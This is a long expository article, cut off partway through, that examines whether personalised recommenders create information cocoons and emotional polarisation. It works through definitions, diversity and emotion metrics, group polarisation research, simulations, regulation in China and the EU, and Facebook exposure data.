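# Information cocoons, filter bubbles and group emotion: does more accurate recommendation inflame or calm social platforms?

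## Information cocoons, recommenders and the measurement of group emotion

An information cocoon is a state in which a person mostly sees information that fits their existing interests and views. The term comes up most often in arguments about social platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Sina Weibo, where software called a recommender picks the posts each user sees by predicting which ones they will respond to. Critics say that recommenders shut people into cocoons, and that groups in cocoons grow angrier and more extreme. Other researchers answer that people have always chosen sources that suit them, and that these choices explain most of the narrowing. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Social Networks*, accept that cocoons reduce variety, but report that more accurate recommendation kept the group's average emotion steadier in their computer simulation of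 a social network.

People in this debate define "cocoon" and "polarisation" differently. Each term has several meanings, and a finding about one meaning may not apply to another.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, predicted the Daily Me, a newspaper whose contents each reader would choose in advance. He welcomed the prospect, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) treated it as a warning in *Republic.com*. As Ethan Zuckerman (2006) later summarised the worry, citizens who make decisions together need some common experience and some exposure to material they would not have looked for, and a society in which everyone reads their own Daily Me would have too little of both.

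Researchers usually trace the phrase "information cocoon" to Sunstein's later book *Infotopia* (2006). *Research on the formation mechanism of information cocoon and individual differences* (Yuan and Wang, 2022) also traces it there, and explains that people who attend only to what interests them eventually become like silkworms inside their own cocoons. Zuckerman noted that Sunstein's examples were governments and firms that managed themselves to avoid uncomfortable truths. Most of the cocoons in *Infotopia* were not news feeds.

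*Enclave Extremism and Journalism's Brave New World*, an essay Sunstein wrote for Nieman Reports during the 2008 US presidential campaign, focuses on individual readers. It describes cocoons as "comfortable spaces in which people can reinforce their own convictions". In his example, a supporter of John McCain could assemble a Daily Me whose only coverage of the other side ridiculed it. Sunstein granted that such self-sorting was old, since many newspapers had political leanings long before the internet, but readers now had greater power to choose which information to let in or keep out. In an interview on Harvard Law School's website about a later book, *#Republic*, he still emphasised that freedom of choice can lead people to sort themselves into echo chambers or information cocoons.

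Eli Pariser, an internet activist, shifted the blame from readers to software. He coined "filter bubble" around 2010 and made it the title of a book in 2011. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he traced the idea to a Google blog post announcing that search was now personalised for everyone. He and a friend tried it and got almost entirely different results. An extract from the book, Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, describes the filters as "prediction engines" that infer what a person will want next from what they have done and what similar people like. Pariser thought the result differed from a partisan newspaper or cable channel in three ways: each person is alone in their bubble, the bubble is invisible because Google does not tell users who it takes them to be, and nobody chooses to enter it.

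Pariser's filter bubble differs from Sunstein's information cocoon in that users don't choose it. Pariser applied this test when the New Statesman asked him whether Twitter was also a filter bubble, given that people follow others like themselves. He replied that Twitter had until recently made few personalised decisions for its users. "I get to choose," he said, and he noted that he saw conservatives there as well as liberals.

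Later writers blurred this distinction. *Information Cocoons in Online Navigation* (2021) describes cocoons in which people are "unconsciously trapped", which is nearly the opposite of a Daily Me. Ren and colleagues attribute modern cocoons mainly to recommendation algorithms and group influence. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* that Sunstein himself came to count algorithms among the causes of echo chambers. In *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) define a cocoon most broadly, as the homogenisation of a user's information from any of several causes. Their definition is the most useful because it describes the condition without assuming its cause, which can then be investigated.

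### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a user, Ana, has ten posts about immigration in her feed one morning, all from the side she already favours. She is in an information cocoon on that topic, regardless of how she got there.

Ana may have unfollowed everyone who annoyed her. Media scholars call this selective exposure, people's tendency to choose information that agrees with their views. Richard Fletcher, in the Reuters Institute's *The truth behind filter bubbles*, also calls it self-selected personalisation, and contrasts it with the pre-selected personalisation that algorithms carry out, sometimes without people's knowledge. If Ana follows accounts on both sides, but the ranking software has pushed one side out of view because she seldom clicked on it, her cocoon is a filter bubble. If her feed is chronological and she has unfollowed nobody, but her friends and colleagues all agree about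 immigration and keep sharing each other's posts, she is in an echo chamber, a network of like-minded people who repeat and reinforce each other's views.

Real cases mix these causes. The software that hid half of Ana's feed learned to do so from what she chose to click. Fletcher concludes that, since people also pick and choose when no algorithm is at work, a personalised feed is fairly compared with what the same people would have selected for themselves, not with an ideally balanced feed.

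Not everyone defines these terms this way. The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of social science research, defines an echo chamber as an enclosed media space that magnifies some messages and insulates them from rebuttal, whatever produced it. A filter bubble is then an echo chamber produced by ranking algorithms. Under this definition, researchers cannot identify an echo chamber from a single platform's data, because a person who hears one side on Twitter may also watch the BBC. Researchers who instead define an echo chamber as a cluster of like-minded accounts can find one in Twitter data alone. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) reports another distinction, in which echo chambers arise when users' interests reinforce themselves and filter bubbles arise when the system narrows the range of items it offers.

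Such differences explain much of the disagreement in the literature. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies from before 2024. Those that looked at homophily, the tendency of similar people to link up, and those that used computational methods often supported the echo chamber hypothesis. Surveys and other research on people's wider media use tended to challenge it. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) found that researchers also use the term "filter bubble" inconsistently. Among 40 empirical studies, they distinguished work on whether algorithms narrow what people are exposed to, whether users' behaviour narrows, and whether users' preferences are reinforced. Part of this inconsistency goes back to Pariser, whose book, they note, uses the term for the loss of chance discoveries, confirmation bias and the easy spread of news about sex and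 gossip.

*Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) quotes the most testable definition, which comes from Michiels and colleagues. They define a technological filter bubble as a decrease over time in the variety of a user's recommendations, in at least one dimension such as topic or source, caused by the choices of those with a stake in the recommendations. Showing a decrease takes at least two measurements, so a single observation of a narrow feed cannot establish a bubble. A feed that narrows in topics but widens in sources would count as a bubble only in the topic dimension.

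### How a recommender works

A large platform has too many posts to score them all each time someone opens the app. The recommender therefore first gathers perhaps several hundred candidates from accounts the user follows, accounts that similar users liked, and whatever is popular that hour.

A statistical model then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each candidate in particular ways. The platform's engineers decide which responses to predict, usually recorded actions such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. These are collectively called engagement, and they may not match what users say they want to see.

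Next the recommender ranks the candidates, often by multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding the results. Suppose a platform counts one reply as worth ten clicks. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a click and a 2 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30. Another post with a 20 per cent chance of a click and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.25, so it ranks lower although the user is twice as likely to click on it. Even if every prediction is exactly right, the order depends on the weights, which people at the platform set.

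The platform records what users do as they scroll, and engineers repeatedly retrain the model on those records, so its predictions depend in part on which posts the platform has already shown. If a post ranks too low to appear, the platform gets no data on how the user would have responded to it, and the model can keep missing tastes that the user never had a chance to show. Designers can counter this by mixing in some unfamiliar posts or by limiting how similar the posts in a feed can be.

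This technical cycle is part of a larger one. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) describe the larger cycle with three variables. What users engage with affects what the recommender shows, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with. Only the first link is part of the software. The other two depend on human psychology and the rest of society, and platform engineers have much less influence over them. Stray and colleagues judged that each link probably exists in some form, though the effects may be small and depend on context. But researchers had measured the links too differently to combine the results into evidence for a complete loop.

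Even a complete loop does not have to escalate indefinitely. People have limited time for their feeds and also hear from friends and family, and a diversification step in the recommender can limit how uniform the feed becomes. Stray and colleagues regard where the loop settles and how long that takes as open and important questions.

### Accuracy and diversity

Recommendation accuracy is how well a recommender predicts the response that its makers trained it to predict. A common way to measure it is precision in the top k, the share of the first k items that drew the response:

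precision at k = (items in the top k that the user responded to) / k

If a user clicks on four of the first five posts, precision in the top five is 0.8. (Ren and colleagues also use the name "recommendation accuracy", or RA, for a setting in their simulation, but theirs fixes how small and how similar the visible set of people or comments is.)

Exposure diversity is how varied the topics, sources or viewpoints in front of a user are. Wang and colleagues measure the variety of topics with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Write pᵢ for the share of the list that belongs to topic i. The entropy of the list is then

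H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the sum runs over all the topics in the list and the unit is the bit. A list about a single topic has an entropy of zero. For a given number of topics, entropy is highest when each has an equal share, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of that number. Wang and colleagues compute the entropy of each user's list and average over users.

A hypothetical user, Ben, likes football, cooking, astronomy, jazz and local news, and will click on any decent post about them. One recommender offers him five football posts, and another offers him one post on each subject. Ben clicks on everything, so each list has a precision of 5/5 = 1. The football list has one topic with a share of 1, so its entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. In the mixed list each topic has a share of 1/5, so the entropy is −5 × (1/5) × log₂(1/5) = log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The two lists are equally accurate,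 but they differ in diversity as much as two five-item lists can.

Accuracy can push a feed to become narrower, but it does not determine how narrow the feed is. If Ben has clicked on football two hundred times and jazz three times, football is the safer recommendation, and a model rewarded only for precision will tend to recommend it.

In his Marginalian interview, Pariser blamed Netflix's cautious recommendations on root mean squared error, which he took to be an algorithm. It is actually a measure of error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings. But his example still holds. If a viewer is certain to rate one film four out of five and equally likely to rate another five or one, a model that minimises squared error predicts the average ratings, 4 and 3. Ranking by those predictions puts the safer film first. A service that ranked films by their chance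 of a five would put the riskier film first, and its predictions could be just as accurate. The caution therefore comes from what the service chose to predict and rank by.

Entropy reflects how evenly a list is spread across topics, which a simple count misses, but it cannot detect narrowing within the labelled categories. Wang and colleagues tested two recommenders, NAML and TANR, on click records from Microsoft News. The recommenders' lists of twenty stories covered nearly the same number of topics, averaging 4.56 for NAML and 4.67 for TANR. But entropy was 1.25 for NAML and 1.64 for TANR, because NAML's lists leaned more heavily on a few of their topics. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* describes a "deep filter bubble", in which a user's feed looks varied by broad category while it converges inside the subcategories.

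Topic labels also omit viewpoint. Five posts about one election from five rival parties have a topic entropy of zero, while five posts on different subjects from one party's press office have a topic entropy of 2.32 bits. A feed with higher topic entropy could therefore show people fewer opposing opinions.

The entropy of one person's list also does not measure whether different people see different things. If a platform sent everybody the same five-topic list, each user's feed would be varied, but all the feeds would be identical. Researchers call the breadth of what one person consumes intra-user diversity and the difference between people inter-user diversity. Pariser's fear that people would lose their common ground concerns too much inter-user diversity, and a user with a very broad feed could still share little of it with anyone else.

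### What "emotional polarisation" can mean

Emotion raises a similar difficulty. Ren and colleagues give each simulated user an emotion between −1 (negative) and 1 (positive), then track the average across all users at each time step. The group's emotional volatility is how far that average moves over time. A simple measure of it is the gap between the average's highest and lowest values.

Emotional spread is how far apart members' emotions are at one moment. A common measure is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each member's emotion and the group mean.

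An example with six users shows how these quantities can differ. All six start at 0. In one case, three move to −0.8 and three to 0.8. In the other, all six move to 0.5.

| State of the six users | Average emotion | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0 (the start) | 0 | 0 |
| Three at −0.8, three at 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the group splits, the average stays at 0 even though half the members are elated and half are miserable. When all six move to 0.5, the average changes but the spread does not. A group with low spread is not necessarily calm, since six furious people at −0.9 have a spread of zero. Both figures would also stay the same if the three users at −0.8 later changed places with the three at 0.8, even though each user would have moved 1.6 points, most of the length of the scale.

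Ren and colleagues found that the average emotion moved less at higher settings of RA, and concluded that more accurate recommendation brings "less emotional polarization". But polarisation ordinarily means that a group's members move apart, which can happen while the average stays steady. Evidence for their conclusion has to come from the emotions of individual users, some of which they also plot.

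The same process can change both the average emotion in a group and its spread. In emotional contagion, people pass emotional states to one another, on platforms mostly through posts and comments. If each of the six users in the split group moved halfway towards the group average, the spread would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 and the average would stay the same. If they all caught the mood of one furious newcomer instead, the spread would also shrink, but the average would fall. Models of opinion sometimes include an opposite force called repulsion, in which people move away from views too distant from their own. Repulsion tends to increase the spread, and it too can leave the average unchanged.

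Measurements of group emotion also depend on how the researcher defines the group. In 2005 Sunstein, Reid Hastie and David Schkade brought together about 60 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions in small groups from the same town. According to Sunstein's Nieman Reports essay, disagreement within the groups fell and the two towns moved further apart. The study measured opinions, not emotions, but the arithmetic is the same, so emotions could converge within each group while the gap between the towns widens.

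Wang and colleagues use "emotional polarization" in a different sense. They score the sentiment of the news stories that a single user has clicked on, and treat a high average with a low variance as a sign of risk, since it suggests that the user keeps returning to stories with the same strong sentiment. Polarisation within a group of users would instead appear as high variance.

Political scientists mostly mean affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Survey researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the rival party 30 has a gap of 50. If both ratings fall by 20 points, to 60 and 10, the gap is still 50, although this person now feels colder towards both parties. The Reuters Institute's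 review distinguishes affective polarisation from ideological polarisation, the degree to which people disagree about political issues. For example, two people may want nearly the same tax rate but still detest each other's party.

No formula converts the mood of a feed into a thermometer gap. The six users who all sit at 0.5 could be enjoying a holiday weekend and still each rate the rival party at 10. The three at 0.8 and the three at −0.8 could be supporters of two football clubs on the night of a cup final who don't disagree about politics.

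## The case that personalised feeds narrow information and inflame groups

Critics who blame personalised feeds for angry politics describe a cycle with five steps. A user responds more often to posts she agrees with. The recommender learns this from her clicks. It then shows her more of these posts and fewer others. She and people like her now mostly meet one another online, and they reinforce each other's views. Finally, their feelings towards people outside the group harden. An angrier user is pickier about what she clicks on, which starts the cycle again. Critics can make this argument without assuming that platforms want anger or that users are unusually gullible.

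### From clicks to a narrower feed

The first three links need very little bias from the user. Suppose that Ana, whose feed was full of agreeable posts about immigration, began with an even mix of both sides. She clicks on 60 per cent of the posts she agrees with and 40 per cent of the others. Suppose also that the recommender sets the share of agreeable posts in her next feed equal to their share of her recent clicks. If the current share is s, the next one is

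s′ = 0.6s / (0.6s + 0.4(1 − s))

The share rises from 50 per cent to 60, 69, 77, 84 and 88 per cent over the first five rounds. After ten rounds it passes 98 per cent, although Ana's taste has not changed.

The share keeps rising because this recommender counts her clicks without adjusting for how many posts of each kind it showed her. Once 77 per cent of her feed is agreeable, most of her clicks would go to agreeable posts even if she had no preference. If the recommender compared her click rates for the two kinds of post instead, the ratio would always be 60 to 40, and a feed filled in that proportion would stay 60 per cent agreeable. Unselected posts also limit the narrowing. If a fifth of every feed is an even mix that ignores her clicks, the share settles at about 76 per cent.

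Evidence from real platforms supports parts of this process. *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers* (Brugnoli, Cinelli and colleagues, 2019) examined the first step among 1.2 million Facebook users who engaged with science or conspiracy news. It distinguished seeking reinforcement from avoiding challenges, both habits within confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks). A recommender can learn the first habit directly from clicks. The second is harder to detect, because a post that a user avoided leaves much the same record as one she never noticed.

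For the second and third links, critics can cite *Human–AI adaptive dynamics drives the emergence of information cocoons* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2023). The researchers analysed more than 500 million records from a video service and Microsoft News, according to Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*. They measured cocoons by entropy, with lower entropy meaning less variety. After a year of use, entropy had fallen for more than 57 per cent of active users, according to a second Tsinghua account, *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system*.

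The 57 per cent figure indicates only a tilt towards narrowing, since entropy would fall for about half of users if it drifted up or down at random. How much the tilt matters depends on how far entropy fell. A fall over time could also reflect the user's influence as well as the recommender's. Someone new to a video app may try a bit of everything and then settle on what she likes. Comparisons between working recommenders can separate the two influences better.

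Piao and colleagues explain the narrowing with a model in which users and algorithms adapt to each other. Similarity-based matching, in which the algorithm offers more of what a person has already seen, pushes the model towards a cocoon, and positive feedback, such as clicks and likes, strengthens the effect. Negative feedback, such as a thumbs-down, and random exploration counteract it. Yong Li, who led the research, advises users who want to get out of a cocoon to give a thumbs-down to things they would normally approve of. He doubts that many people can escape on their own, and wants governments to regulate.

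The model has three states: diversification, partial cocoons and deep cocoons. It predicts critical transitions between them, which are thresholds where a small change in the settings moves the whole system into a different state. If real platforms have such thresholds, engineers could push many users into deep cocoons with a minor adjustment to a recommender, and might release them with another. But the thresholds are predictions from simulations that the team started from the video and news data, whereas the fall in entropy was measured.

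Sun and Zhang (2026) simulated the feedback loop between users and a recommender in *Simulation for Formation Mechanism of Information Cocoons Based on User-Algorithm Bidirectional Feedback*, published in the Journal of Jilin University. Each simulated user has a set of interests, a degree of openness and a strength of confirmation bias. The recommender combines two standard methods, suggesting items that similar users liked and items that resemble what the user liked before. The degree of personalisation most strongly affected how strong the cocoons became and how quickly they formed. Users who started with more varied interests were at lower risk, and openness affected how users took in unfamiliar information. All three factors together determined how polarised the users' final views were.

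This supports the critics on one point, since more personalisation produced stronger cocoons among otherwise similar users. It also shows that the same recommender can affect two people quite differently. But Sun and Zhang chose the rules for how simulated users respond to what they see, so their results show the effects of those rules, but not how closely real users match them.

In the statistical model that Qu and Xu (2026) present in *解构“信息茧房”* ("Deconstructing the 'information cocoon'"), perceived personalisation and cognitive bias reinforced each other and deepened cocoons. Users who found the algorithm more transparent were less cocooned, partly because they searched more actively for information. Qu and Xu state that they measured users' perceptions of the algorithms' personalisation and transparency, which may differ from how the algorithms worked.

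*Users Polarization on Facebook and Youtube* (Bessi, Zollo and colleagues, 2016) compared how 12 million users consumed the same videos on the two platforms, which used different algorithms to promote content. Echo chambers formed on both, and the researchers concluded that the content drove them. This suggests that the details of a platform's algorithm matter less than critics sometimes assume. It does not rule out a role for recommenders, since both platforms promoted content according to users' preferences.

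### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

Critics expect narrow feeds to make people's views more extreme, mainly because social psychologists have found that when a group discusses an issue, it tends to move towards a more extreme point in the direction its members already leaned. Sunstein's *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) brought this finding to the attention of lawyers and political theorists. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives an example in which people rate the chance of reaching a sales target from zero to eight. A group whose median answer is six before the discussion will usually settle on seven, while a group whose median is three will usually settle on two.

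The research began with experiments on risk by J.A.F. Stoner, then a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He asked management students how good the odds should be before, for example, someone gives up a secure job to join a new company. They answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered alone again. Twelve of the thirteen groups became more willing to take risks. When the students answered alone the second time, 39 per cent of their answers moved towards risk, 16 per cent moved towards caution and 45 per cent stayed the same. The direction of the shift depended on where the group had started, and later experimenters found questions on which groups became more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain.

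Sunstein describes two mechanisms, both with strong experimental support. One is a limited pool of arguments. Suppose six people favour tighter immigration rules, and each can think of three reasons for them and one against. If the reasons are all different and everyone shares theirs, each person ends up with eighteen reasons for and six against, so the margin grows from two to twelve without anyone lying. Sunstein stresses that people who change their minds this way are behaving reasonably, given what they have heard. The problem is that the group included nobody who knew the other arguments.

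The other mechanism is social comparison. People want to hold a certain position relative to others, perhaps a little bolder than average, and they can only judge this once they know what the others think. In one experiment, people who learned the others' positions but did not discuss them shifted about half as far as people who did both. Sunstein cautioned that the people who had no discussion might have been treating the others' views as evidence rather than protecting their image. Either way, the result is particularly relevant to social platforms, where people see many strangers' opinions and like counts without joining an argument.

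Glaeser and Sunstein, in *Extremism and Social Learning*, add that people don't adjust enough for the ways their own group is unusual, and call such people "Credulous Bayesians". (A Bayesian revises beliefs in proportion to the evidence.) A recommender makes this mistake easy to make. If software picks ten posts because Ana is likely to agree with them, their agreement is weak evidence of what people in general think. If she does not know how the software chose them, she may treat them as ten independent opinions.

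Sunstein thought the internet could make polarisation worse. He described an experiment in which some participants sat in the same office and others worked at computers in separate rooms, where they could not see each other. The experimenters emphasised group membership to only some of them. Polarisation was strongest among people in separate rooms who had been reminded that they belonged to a group, and weakest among those in separate rooms who had not. Many internet discussion groups combine anonymity with a strong shared identity, and Sunstein speculated that they might breed extremism.

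The law has exceptions. Groups drawn equally from two opposed sides tended to move towards the middle, though less so on familiar public questions such as capital punishment. In deliberative polls organised by the political scientist James Fishkin, people with varied views discussed an issue after receiving written material about it, and he found no systematic polarisation. In one poll in England, the share who thought that imprisoning more offenders was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57 to 38 per cent. A critic of personalised feeds can accept these findings, which suggest that the mix of people and arguments decides the outcome, because a recommender controls part of that mix.

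Feeds differ greatly from these experiments because people use them every day for years, whereas Stoner's students met once. Sunstein reasoned that repeated discussions should make a group's views more extreme each time, until its members went beyond where any of them had started. He called this a thought experiment and knew of no study that had tested it. He also noted that existing research did not explain why groups stop polarising. Experimenters have measured the fourth link for single discussions, but critics have to assume that it continues over months of scrolling.

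### Polarisation without discussion

Group discussion may not be necessary. Lefebvre, Deroy and Bahrami (2024), in *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, simulated 10,000 people who never interact. On each of 90 days, every person states which of two things, such as policies, they prefer. They then receive one piece of news about each, which is good (+1) or bad (−1) with equal probability, so neither is better.

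Each person has an attitude Q towards each policy. It starts at 0, and every piece of news moves it part of the way towards +1 or −1:

new Q = old Q + α × (news − old Q)

Confirmation bias enters through α, the learning rate. In the main version, α is 0.3 for news that confirms the choice the person has just made (good news about the preferred policy or bad news about the other) and 0.1 for news that contradicts it. Starting from 0, one good story about the preferred policy raises its Q to 0.3, but one bad story lowers it only to −0.1.

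If someone keeps preferring the same policy, the upward and downward pulls on its Q balance on average when

0.5 × 0.3 × (1 − Q) = 0.5 × 0.1 × (1 + Q)

which gives Q = 0.5. By the same reasoning, the other policy's Q settles around −0.5. With equal learning rates, both would average 0. Chance decides which policy each person comes to prefer, and the bias then keeps them there, so the population divides into two camps. In the simulations these camps were clear when the bias was strong (learning rates of 0.35 and 0.05) and hardly visible when it was weak (0.25 and 0.15).

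Lefebvre and colleagues then added a filter bubble. From the eighth day, a person's chance of getting good news about a policy equalled the share of their past statements that favoured it. For someone who had favoured one policy nine times out of ten, the balance in the equation above moves from 0.5 to about 0.93. They also modelled echo chambers, where the chance of getting news that confirmed a person's view grew with the number of people in the same camp. Both additions made attitudes more extreme and sped up the division.

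In a further, more worrying test, the researchers ruled out bad news about one of the policies after day 90, making that policy clearly the better choice. Extreme opposition to it disappeared when people had only a moderate confirmation bias, but an extreme group kept opposing it when people were also in echo chambers or filter bubbles. If real feeds work this way, their worst effect may be to stop people from correcting their mistakes.

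The simulation's moderate learning rates come from averages that researchers fitted to people's behaviour in laboratory learning tasks, but its filter bubble has no such basis in data. The simulation assumes that a feed delivers more confirming news, which is what critics need to show about real feeds. Confirmation bias also produced two camps without any filtering, so people who blame users more than algorithms can cite the same model. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that platforms might polarise people partly by giving them many chances to state an opinion, because in earlier experiments the bias disappeared when participants copied someone else's choice instead of making their own.

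### From agreement to hostility

Groups can become more different without becoming hostile. *The information cocoon paradox*, a study of online shopping, found that cocoons brought consumers within a group closer to consensus and widened the differences between groups. Shoppers with different tastes have little reason to be hostile to each other, so the fifth link needs separate evidence.

Sunstein offered several reasons to expect hostility. People in a feud tend to talk only to their own side, which feeds their outrage and makes them more certain of their version of events. In experiments, groups polarised more when a rival group was present. He also quoted the psychologist David Myers, who described how residents discussing proposals for halfway houses and prisons went from private worries to "overt paranoia and hostility". *Beijing's internet censors have a new target* (Lim, 2024) reports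 that people blamed nationalist rhetoric on Chinese social media after an attack on a Japanese mother and child in Suzhou, in which a Chinese woman died trying to protect them. Companies including Tencent and NetEase later cracked down on anti-Japanese content. The case illustrates the fear well, but it cannot show that a recommender contributed to the crime.

Critics can cite *Echo Chambers* (Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues, 2016) for data on mood. The study covered comments on Italian Facebook pages about science and about conspiracy theories from January 2010 to April 2012. It assigned users to the science or conspiracy community if at least 95 per cent of their comments were on that community's pages. Software classified each comment as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (+1). In both communities, users who commented more were more negative on average. Each community as a whole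 was also more negative on busier days.

The pattern was less clear among users with at least 100 comments. Average sentiment still fell as activity increased among followers of science pages, but rose among followers of conspiracy pages. A second measure, based on the difference between the numbers of negative and positive comments, became more negative with activity in both communities.

Del Vicario and colleagues found that heavy commenters in closed communities were gloomier or angrier, and they interpret this as an effect of involvement in an echo chamber. The correlation could also arise because people who are already angry comment more. A negative comment on a science page might be an attack on believers in a conspiracy theory or an expression of regret about a failed space mission, so the sentiment of comments does not show whether these users came to dislike outsiders more. The researchers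 also did not measure what Facebook's ranking software had shown these users, so they could not tell whether personalised feeds had made them gloomier or angrier.

He and Fan (2025), in *Emotion as a cross-layer mechanism in filter bubbles*, argue that researchers have put emotion in the wrong place. Instead of treating it as the last result of a filter bubble, they see it as a cause that operates at three levels. At the cognitive level, anger and a sense of threat lead people to look for support and to examine it less carefully. At the social level, shared feelings bind a group together and mark who belongs to it. At the algorithmic level, a recommender that learns from people's reactions also learns from their emotional ones, and gives them more of what provoked them. (Audits of ranked feeds have tested how much hostile content this delivers.)

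He and Fan illustrate the whole cycle with search engines. People with strong political identities tend to use hostile or moralising search terms. The results confirm their views and prompt more searches of the same kind. The filtering here starts before any algorithm sorts the results, and He and Fan conclude that more varied recommendations would not be enough to reduce polarisation. They describe algorithms as amplifying people's preferences rather than creating them, a much milder charge than Pariser's original one.

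He and Fan's article is a review and presents no new data. They acknowledge that research on filter bubbles relies mostly on observations from a single point in time and on records of platform activity. Observing their cycle directly would require following the same people from an attitude to an emotion to a choice of information, and few studies do this.

### Regulation against cocoons

Governments have acted on this view without waiting for such studies. Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require platforms to let users switch off algorithmic recommendation or choose a version that does not target their personal characteristics, according to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules also direct platforms to promote "mainstream value orientations". They do not mention cocoons, but a campaign that the Cyberspace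 Administration of China announced in November 2024 did. Companies had until the end of that year to inspect their own algorithms, and officials could demand further changes by 14 February 2025, Lim reports. In 2026 the regulator also pursued a campaign against unfair algorithms in food delivery, ride-hailing and online shopping, according to Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, still listed information cocoons among the problems of algorithms in December 2026 in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), an article for the Communist Party journal Qiushi that also mentions "one-click cocoon-breaking" functions on platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict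 someone's interests or behaviour. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, recommended in 2026 that its member states give users "meaningful control over their online experience". An option to switch off personalisation addresses the second and third links of the critics' chain, but only for people who use it, and they still decide whom to follow and what to click on.

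## The case that people's own choices matter more than the algorithm

Researchers who doubt the filter bubble think that most people see a fair mixture of political views online, and that when someone's information does narrow, it is mainly because of the people they follow and the links they click. They also think the filter bubble is a poor explanation for political polarisation. They can accept that recommenders personalise feeds, as long as personalisation has little effect compared with people's own choices.

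In 2016, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues concluded in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?* that there was little evidence to justify the worry. The media scholars Axel Bruns, in *Filter bubble* (2019), and Peter Dahlgren, in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* (2021), have since set out the position at length. Both argue mainly from other people's research.

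### How mixed people's information is

Bruns begins with search engines because Pariser opened his book with two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Only one of them got news about the spill. Three studies from 2018, in the United States and Germany, found that people with different politics and interests got heavily overlapping results. In the American study, Google News sent searchers overwhelmingly to long-established newspapers and television networks.

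Bruns cites a Pew survey from before the 2016 US election in which only 23 per cent of Facebook users and 17 per cent of Twitter users said that most people in their networks shared their political beliefs. More than a quarter of respondents had blocked or unfriended someone over political content, which they would hardly have needed to do if an algorithm had already hidden it. But Pew also remarked, as Dahlgren notes, that many users pay little attention to their contacts' politics. Some of those who did not report a like-minded network may therefore have had one without knowing it.

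Bruns also suspects that Sunstein and Pariser, who follow politics closely, mistake their own habits for everyone's. Most people use Facebook for other things and see political news by accident. A 2017 analysis for the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found that followers of rival parties' Facebook pages often used the same pages about news, entertainment and sport. Only followers of the far-right AfD differed much from this pattern.

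Dahlgren also draws on psychology, where there is much better evidence that people seek information they agree with than that they avoid information they disagree with. One meta-analysis, which pooled many experiments, put people's preference for supporting information at 0.36 standard deviations, a fairly modest effect. For political information it was 0.46. Even extremists do not seem to avoid the other side. In one study, visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as visitors to Yahoo! News to visit the New York Times site in the same month, perhaps to monitor their opponents.

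Dahlgren also studied Swedish audiences, using surveys of 103,589 people going back to 1986, a two-year panel of 2,254 people, and an experiment, according to the research news service idw. Møller Hartley and Chimirri, who reported on the thesis defence, write that Dahlgren found little evidence of media echo chambers.

These findings are strong evidence against Pariser's picture of a person sealed in a private bubble, but weaker evidence against partial narrowing. Bruns defines a filter bubble as a group whose members choose to communicate with each other "to the exclusion of outsiders". This definition does not mention the algorithm, and it does not cover partial narrowing. If the other side's share of Ana's feed fell from 40 to 20 per cent, she would see half as much of that side as before but would not be in a bubble by Bruns's definition. To find out how much of the fall was due to Ana's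 choices and how much to the software, a researcher needs to know what was available to her, what the platform showed her and what she clicked on.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) used Facebook's data on 10.1 million US users who had stated their political affiliation on their profiles. The data ran from July 2014 to January 2015 and included 226,000 links to stories about politics, national news or world affairs. The researchers scored each story by the average affiliation of the people who shared it. A story shared mostly by conservatives was "cross-cutting" for a liberal, and vice versa.

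If users had received stories from random people on Facebook, about 45 per cent of the stories would have been cross-cutting for liberals and 40 per cent for conservatives. Among stories their friends shared, the figures were 24 and 35 per cent. Ranking then made liberals 8 per cent less likely to see a cross-cutting story than an agreeable one, and conservatives 5 per cent less likely. When both kinds appeared, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on the cross-cutting one, and conservatives 17 per cent less likely.

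| Cross-cutting share of stories | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| From random users | 45% | 40% |
| From friends | 24% | 35% |
| In the feed after ranking | about 22% | about 34% |
| Clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

(The last two rows apply the reductions for ranking and clicking to the stories that friends shared, and treat every story as either agreeable or cross-cutting.)

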